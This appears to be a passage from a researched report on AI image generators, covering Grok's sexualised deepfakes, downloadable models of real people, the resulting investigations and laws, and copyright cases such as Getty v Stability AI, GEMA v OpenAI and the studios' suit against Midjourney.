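Grok's output changed quickly after X changed the product. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half at the turn of the year to under 10% by 13 and 14 January. Paying users had made 22% of the images before the first limit and made almost all of them afterwards. If these users had carried on as before, the paywall would have removed 78% of the images without changing what the rest showed. The fall in the share therefore points to new filters, although paying users may also have become more cautious. There was no comparison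 group, but the speed of the change strongly suggests that X had a practical way to prevent most of these images.

The paywall also gave the company a financial reason to keep meeting the remaining demand. Virginia's attorney general argues that it "simply made that generation profitable", according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Virginia's lawsuit alleges that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean someone is underage. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. No court has tested Virginia's claims yet, but the instructions would help explain why simple requests worked.

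Removing images after publication worked less well than preventing them. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still available on X. Engadget reported that some images could still be opened at their direct URLs after X had removed the posts.

The episode is much weaker evidence of how often other generators produce such images. Researchers could count Grok's pictures because its account posted them in public, but most services deliver pictures privately. Three million images in 11 days is about 1.9 million a week, or 0.05% of the 4 billion images that OpenAI's products generate weekly. There is no evidence that OpenAI's rate is that high, but outsiders could not detect such a rate by watching social media. Grok's 65% is not a reliable estimate for other generators, or even for Grok in a quieter month, because Musk's posts and the public requests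 encouraged people to imitate one another.

Grok's output is also difficult to compare with that of older sites. The forum Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, and Conger and colleagues report that Grok surpassed such collections within days. But a video takes more work than an edited photograph, and one woman may appear in hundreds of Grok's pictures. Nobody has published a count of the people affected. *Sexualized images on X*, written by Marsh for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that the problem of sexual deepfakes on X extends well beyond Grok, and says the company blocked the group's research into them.

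### Models made to depict one person

People can make sexual images of a real person without Grok or any other hosted product by training a small add-on, usually a LoRA, on photographs of that person and loading it into an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute searched the descriptions of models on the sharing sites Civitai and Hugging Face. They found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women.

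Training one of these variants can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Because so few pictures are needed, private people can be targeted too, and some of the variants depicted Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

The count covers models, so it doesn't measure how many images people made or how many were sexual. Someone may download a variant and never use it, or use it for a harmless portrait. But many of the descriptions signalled an intent to produce intimate images, even though the sites' rules prohibited this.

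Payment companies had more influence on Civitai than those rules did. In May 2025, Civitai's card processor stopped serving the site because of its explicit generated content. Civitai banned models and images depicting real people that month, also citing new laws. Mr. Deepfakes closed in May too, after losing a service provider. Users had already saved many of the banned Civitai models, and 404 Media reported in July that they had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Removing models from a popular site makes them harder for casual users to find, but it doesn't delete the copies that people have downloaded.

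### Investigations and lawsuits over Grok

Governments reacted quickly to Grok but took longer to reach decisions. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January 2026, and Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 12 January. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case against X the same day. California's attorney general followed on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January.

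Ofcom's case against X was still open at its update of 14 October. By then, Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, according to the regulator's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It set aside X's duties to protect children from pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It must first issue provisional findings and let X respond.

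The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act was also undecided at the beginning of December. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed its chatbot, Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". AI Forensics notes that X did acknowledge generative AI in general as a significant source of risk.

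In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and argues that X misled the public in January about its new limits. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, describes separate claims from people who say Grok made naked images from photographs of them as children. SpaceX told investors before its stock market listing that legal risks linked to Grok could exceed €460 million, according to Clubic, but no court has ordered it to pay such a sum.

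xAI has meanwhile sued users. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that the first case, in July, accused a man in South Carolina of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. The company had brought at least three such cases by November. In response to the state lawsuits, it said that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics and that people who try to create such material should face prosecution. Even if a user is guilty, the company may also be at fault for failing to prevent the image.

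### Whom the laws bind

Laws on intimate images differ in whether they apply to the person who makes a picture, the person who shares it, the platform that carries it or the company that supplies the generator.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish images | Not to publish intimate images, real or generated, without consent |
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms with users' content | To remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request |
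| UK intimate-image offences | Individuals | Not to share, create or request such images without consent |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users share content, among others | To assess the risk of illegal content, limit it and remove it |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms | To assess and reduce risks, including from illegal content |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers of AI systems, and deployers who use them for this purpose | Not to supply or use systems that make such images |

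The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, and its requirement that platforms remove intimate images took effect a year later. A person who publishes an intimate image of an adult can face up to two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. The Act doesn't require companies to stop their generators from making these images, and it doesn't prohibit making one and keeping it private. Its definition of an intimate image centres on exposed genitals or female nipples, sexual fluids and explicit conduct. Most of Grok's bikini pictures would probably fall outside that definition, however distressing they were to the women in them.

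British law also covers creating such images. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that sharing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to, was already illegal, and that creating or requesting one would be illegal from 6 February. These offences apply to individuals. X is regulated under the Online Safety Act, which generally doesn't cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet or sharing the result with others, so Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. Data protection law may apply more widely, and Britain's Information Commissioner is examining how X and xAI used personal data to develop and run Grok.

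Likeness laws protect people from more than sexual images, but they vary by country. China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, generally requires consent to make, use or publish someone's image and prohibits forging a likeness with information technology. In 2025, Italy made it a crime to spread deceptive AI-altered images that cause unjust harm to the person shown. Denmark's government proposed that year to give everyone rights over realistic digital imitations of their face, body and voice, with exceptions for parody and satire. The United States has no general national law of this kind and relies largely on state rights of publicity. Tennessee's version, the ELVIS Act, also applies to people who knowingly distribute a tool whose main purpose is to produce an identifiable person's likeness without permission. That wording seems to fit a downloadable model of one actress much better than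 a general image generator.

The EU's ban on nudification tools, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, is aimed more directly at developers. According to the text quoted in Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the ban covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A supplier breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to make such material. The supplier of a general image generator can also break it if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", requires no significant technical modification, and isn't prevented because the safeguards are inadequate. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards.

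The ban would cover a private app that undresses people on request, which the Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act mostly don't. But putting a clothed woman into a bikini doesn't obviously expose her intimate parts, so the ban may not cover many of the edits that caused the scandal. It is also unclear how the ban would apply to open-weight models, because a regulator or court would have to decide whether loading a ready-made model of one person counts as a significant modification. And the Act doesn't treat someone acting privately as a deployer, so a teenager making a nude picture of a classmate is still a matter for national criminal law.

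Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the limit is whichever is lower. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the day the ban took effect. The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta to explain how they prevent the spread of such tools. Apple and Google had previously removed similar apps from their stores, but both kept Grok available during the January surge.

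## Court cases over copied works

Legislators have written new rules for sexual images of real people, but copyright disputes over generators mostly depend on older laws. The cases raise separate questions about whether a developer may train on protected images, whether the trained model contains copies, and who is responsible when a user receives an infringing picture. A developer can win on one question and lose on another. Few courts have ruled on image generators, and some of the most important rulings concern text.

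| Case | What courts have decided | What they haven't |
|---|---|---|
| Getty Images v Stability AI (UK) | The weights are not an infringing copy, but a few generated watermarks infringed trade marks | Getty's appeal about the weights |
| GEMA v OpenAI (Germany) | A language model contained copies of song lyrics | The appeal |
| Andersen v Stability AI (US) | The artists' main copyright claims could proceed | Whether the claims are true |
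| Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. v Midjourney (US) | Disputes over which evidence each side must hand over | Whether Midjourney infringed |

### Getty's narrowed case

Getty Images, a photo agency, accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion on millions of its pictures without permission. Stability admitted that the LAION-2B-en dataset contained about 12.3 million items from Getty's collection and that it had trained on at least some of Getty's copyright works. But Getty dropped the training claim before the London trial ended. According to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the claim depended on copying in the United Kingdom, and Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training there. Bird & Bird's *Stability AI defeats Getty Images copyright claims in first of its kind*, written by Stability's solicitors, explains that Getty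 had inferred that the training took place in Britain partly because the company was registered and had developers there.

Getty also dropped its claim about infringing outputs, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples. The judge, Joanna Smith, later dismissed both claims but wanted her order to record that Getty had abandoned them, so that no one could suggest she had ruled on them. The case therefore doesn't establish whether training in Britain on protected pictures would be lawful.

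Getty won part of its trade mark claim. Stable Diffusion had trained on so many watermarked previews that it sometimes drew a version of the watermark on new pictures. Smith found that Stability had infringed the iStock trade marks with version 1 models used through its own online services, and the Getty Images marks with version 2. Stability was liable even though its terms made users responsible for what they generated.

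She called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". They depended on three example pictures, and she could not tell how many similar ones users had generated. For two later models, Getty had no evidence that any British user had produced a watermark. The findings also don't mean the model copied a photograph, because a distorted watermark can appear on a new scene.

### Whether the weights are a copy

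Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stable Diffusion was an illegal import. British law prohibits importing or distributing an "infringing copy", which includes an imported article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the United Kingdom. Getty argued that Stability had to copy photographs onto servers to train the model, that this copying would have been unlawful in Britain, and that the resulting weights were therefore an infringing copy, whether or not they contained any photograph.

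Smith agreed that an "article" can be an electronic file and that downloading the model in Britain counts as importing it. But she held that an article is an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy of the work at some point. In an earlier case, a memory chip had held a Sony work for a fraction of a second, and the court had treated the chip as an infringing copy for that time only. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held any of Getty's photographs, because they were only the product of patterns learned in training.

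An expert witness, Professor Brox, supported this by comparing file sizes. LAION-5B takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded, and the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.4 take up 3.44 gigabytes, so the dataset is about 64,000 times as large. That leaves roughly 0.6 bytes of weights for each of the 5.86 billion images, less than a single letter of text takes up.

By this calculation, the model can't store all the images, but it could store a few. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports that Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced 109 of its training images. As JPEG files of 50 kilobytes each, these would take up about 5.5 megabytes, less than 0.2% of the size of the weights. Experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of training images. However, Getty didn't argue that the model had memorised any of Getty's works, and Smith saw no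 evidence that it had.

In the High Court of Justice's December decision in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a question on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". She refused Stability permission to appeal on the trade marks. The Court of Appeal heard Getty's case in November 2026, and no judgment had been reported by early December. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* points out that the appeal won't settle every British question about AI and copyright.

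A win for Getty would matter most to developers who publish their models' weights. Smith found that British users had probably downloaded later versions of Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions of times. But when they used DreamStudio, Stability's hosted service, the model stayed on servers abroad, so nobody imported it. If her view on imports stands, a developer could avoid this kind of liability by keeping its model on foreign servers.

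### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

A week after Smith's judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached a different result about a language model. GEMA, which represents composers, songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT reproduced them when asked simple questions, such as what a song's refrain was. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, and the court considered the texts too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

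Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* explains why the judges concluded that the model contained copies of song lyrics in the legal sense. They relied on computer science research showing that training data can become embedded in a model and remain retrievable, and on the fact that simple prompts retrieved the lyrics. GEMA didn't have to identify which of the model's weights held which song.

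RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reports that the court ruled that the memorised lyrics and ChatGPT's answers both infringed copyright. It held OpenAI responsible for the answers, rather than the users who typed the questions. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judges thought the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows some automated analysis of protected works, clearly didn't apply. The court granted most of GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, but according to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) it dismissed a claim that ChatGPT wrongly attributed altered lyrics. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court.

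The two courts had different evidence and applied different tests. GEMA could show that the model output its members' lyrics, while Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion stored none of its photographs. The Munich judges asked whether the model held the lyrics in a retrievable form, and Smith asked whether an imported article was, or had ever been, a copy. A claimant who proved that a model had memorised a particular photograph might therefore succeed even on Smith's reasoning.

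Neither judgment is good evidence about how models work in general, because a court accepts facts that neither side disputes and rules against a party on any point it has to prove but brings no evidence for. Experiments that search a model's output for copies are much better evidence of how often models memorise pictures. Trials are more useful for revealing documents that companies would otherwise keep private. In a February 2023 email that Getty obtained for its case, a Stability employee wrote that every model in development was "not releasable", and gave copied logos and artworks as one reason.

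The Munich judges saw no need to ask the EU's highest court for guidance, but they noted that a Hungarian case before it would clarify how EU law applies to such models. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to that court suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles. The court often follows its advisers but doesn't have to.

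### Fair use and training in the United States

Getty says Stability trained Stable Diffusion in the United States, where the central question is whether training is fair use. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that Getty has withdrawn its American case from Delaware and refiled it in Northern California, where a court may consider the training claim that Getty had to drop in London.

Developers argue that they copy pictures only to learn general patterns from them, which is a different purpose from displaying or selling the originals. They also say that most generated pictures don't closely resemble any single training image, and that tracing and paying the owners of billions of web images would be impractical. Rightsholders reply that developers copy whole works for profit and then sell a service that competes with the works' creators. They also dispute that licensing is impractical. Since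 2023, Getty has offered a generator that it developed with NVIDIA and trained on its licensed creative library.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on training with books in June 2025. One of them, William Alsup, held that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. The authors who sued hadn't claimed that Claude gave users infringing text, and Alsup noted that Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to prevent this. He said infringing outputs would have made it a different case.

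Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. But he thought training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with competing works. Alsup had rejected this argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well would produce more competing books.

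This disagreement matters to stock photographers because a company that generates a picture of an office meeting no longer has to license one, even if the new picture resembles no existing photograph. That lost sale could count against the generator's developer under Chhabria's approach, but probably not under Alsup's.

The US Copyright Office took a position closer to Chhabria's in a pre-publication report in May 2025. It concluded that only some training is fair use. In its view, using huge numbers of works commercially to produce competing content goes beyond fair use, especially if the developer obtained the works illegally. It also thought that effective safeguards against copied outputs would help a developer's defence. Courts can consider the Office's view but don't have to adopt it.

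Rightsholders won a larger victory on 29 September 2026. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research service on material from Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters. The decision may help rightsholders less against image generators, because Ross competed directly with Thomson Reuters and its tool found existing court opinions instead of generating new works.

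In Andersen v Stability AI, which began in January 2023, Sarah Andersen, Karla Ortiz and other artists claim that image generator companies copied their works for training and that Stable Diffusion itself contains compressed copies. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick allowed the main copyright claims against Stability, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway to proceed. The claims rely partly on a statement by Stability's former chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them.

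That is a ratio of 50,000 to 1, close to the 64,000 to 1 that Brox used in London to show that the model could not store its training images. The chief executive's remark can't be true of every picture, because the file is too small to hold them all, but it may be true of some. Orrick didn't have to decide this, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks only whether they would amount to infringement.

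Evox Productions accuses Stability, Runway and DeviantArt of training on at least 100,000 of its car photographs, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

### The studios' case against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in California in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. They allege that Midjourney's generator produces their characters on request, including Bart Simpson, Darth Vader, Superman and Batman. This may be easier to prove than a claim that a model copied a photograph. Copyright can protect a character's design in any pose, so the studios don't need to match each picture to one frame of a film.

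They also accuse Midjourney of choosing not to use tools it already had, arguing in their complaint that the company restricts nudity and violence and could restrict their characters in the same way. No court has ruled on this. Zhang and colleagues found that a filter for nudity does little against cartoon characters, so Midjourney would need new filters. But a list of forbidden words could probably block most requests that name a character.

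Midjourney's main defence is that training on pictures of protected characters is fair use. It also wants to show that the studios do similar things themselves. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that in June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their own use of AI, but rejected Midjourney's broader requests. The order covers only the studios' use of AI for images and videos aimed at consumers, according to Сизов (2026) in *Midjourney*, an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

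Midjourney is trying to remove this limit. It argues that if the studios have built generators for storyboards or early ideas, this would show that the whole industry trains AI on unlicensed works. Evidence of a common practice might help Midjourney, but it wouldn't make the practice lawful. David Singer, the studios' lead lawyer, has called the request a fishing expedition. He says the studios only want to stop Midjourney copying their films and programmes, not to close the company.

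The company also wants every prompt the studios typed into its generator and every result, not only those that produced alleged copies. This would show how many attempts it took to get the examples in the complaints. A picture of Darth Vader that appears on the first attempt is much stronger evidence than one chosen from hundreds. But even the full set wouldn't show how often ordinary users get copies, because the studios were looking for their own characters.

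Responsibility for the pictures is also in dispute. Under American law, a company infringes directly if it makes the copy itself, and it can be liable for contributory infringement if it helps or encourages someone else to infringe. With a hosted generator, the user types the prompt but the company's computers make the picture.

In March 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability in a case about Cox, an internet provider whose customers had shared music illegally. Midjourney then asked the court in California to reject the studios' contributory infringement claim. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios accuse Midjourney of misreading the decision, which they say still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. The comparison with Cox is also weak in one respect, because Midjourney trained the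 model that generates the images, whereas an internet provider carries other people's files. The judge had not decided the motion by mid-October. Even if Midjourney wins the motion, the direct infringement claim will continue.

An order of 29 September 2026 may be the most useful development for understanding the model. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports that Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the image and video data used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model. The copy must include captions and any stored vectors that represent the images. Someone at Midjourney must declare under penalty of perjury that the company has left nothing out. Both sides agreed to this, so the order doesn't mean the judge thinks Midjourney infringed.

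The order gives the rightsholders' experts the kind of access to training data that Cohen's proposal requires. They could count how many pictures of each character Midjourney used and check whether any generated picture is nearly identical to a film frame. Their findings could establish what the company copied for training, but a judge or jury would still have to decide whether the copying was fair. Outside researchers will learn the results only if they appear in public filings or at a trial.

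### Blocks, licences and indemnities

Stability responded to Getty by blocking the prompts behind Getty's examples, which largely gave Getty what it could have won on its outputs claim. But someone who had already downloaded the model could presumably still use those prompts. Stability also filtered watermarked images from the training data for version 2 of the model. In its tests, Getty could not generate an iStock watermark with version 2, but the model could still produce a Getty Images one.

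Some developers have bought licences. Getty signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2026. Gould (2026), in *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, describes it as a display agreement, and permission to display a photograph doesn't by itself include permission to train on it. Disney announced in December 2025 that it would license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for use in generated videos and images, while continuing to sue Midjourney. Such deals may help rightsholders in court because they show that a market for licences exists.

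Several companies also offer indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's costs if a rightsholder sues over a generated picture. Adobe, Getty, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all introduced some form of indemnity for business customers in 2023. The promises have conditions, such as Microsoft's requirement that customers leave its safety filters on and not infringe deliberately. An indemnity gives the developer a financial reason to keep copies rare, though it doesn't prevent copying or pay artists who never sue.

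People who run open-weight models often have no such protection. The licence for Stable Diffusion 2 includes the term "You are accountable for the Output you generate". This term doesn't settle whether a copyright holder could also sue the developer, since the copyright holder never agreed to the licence.
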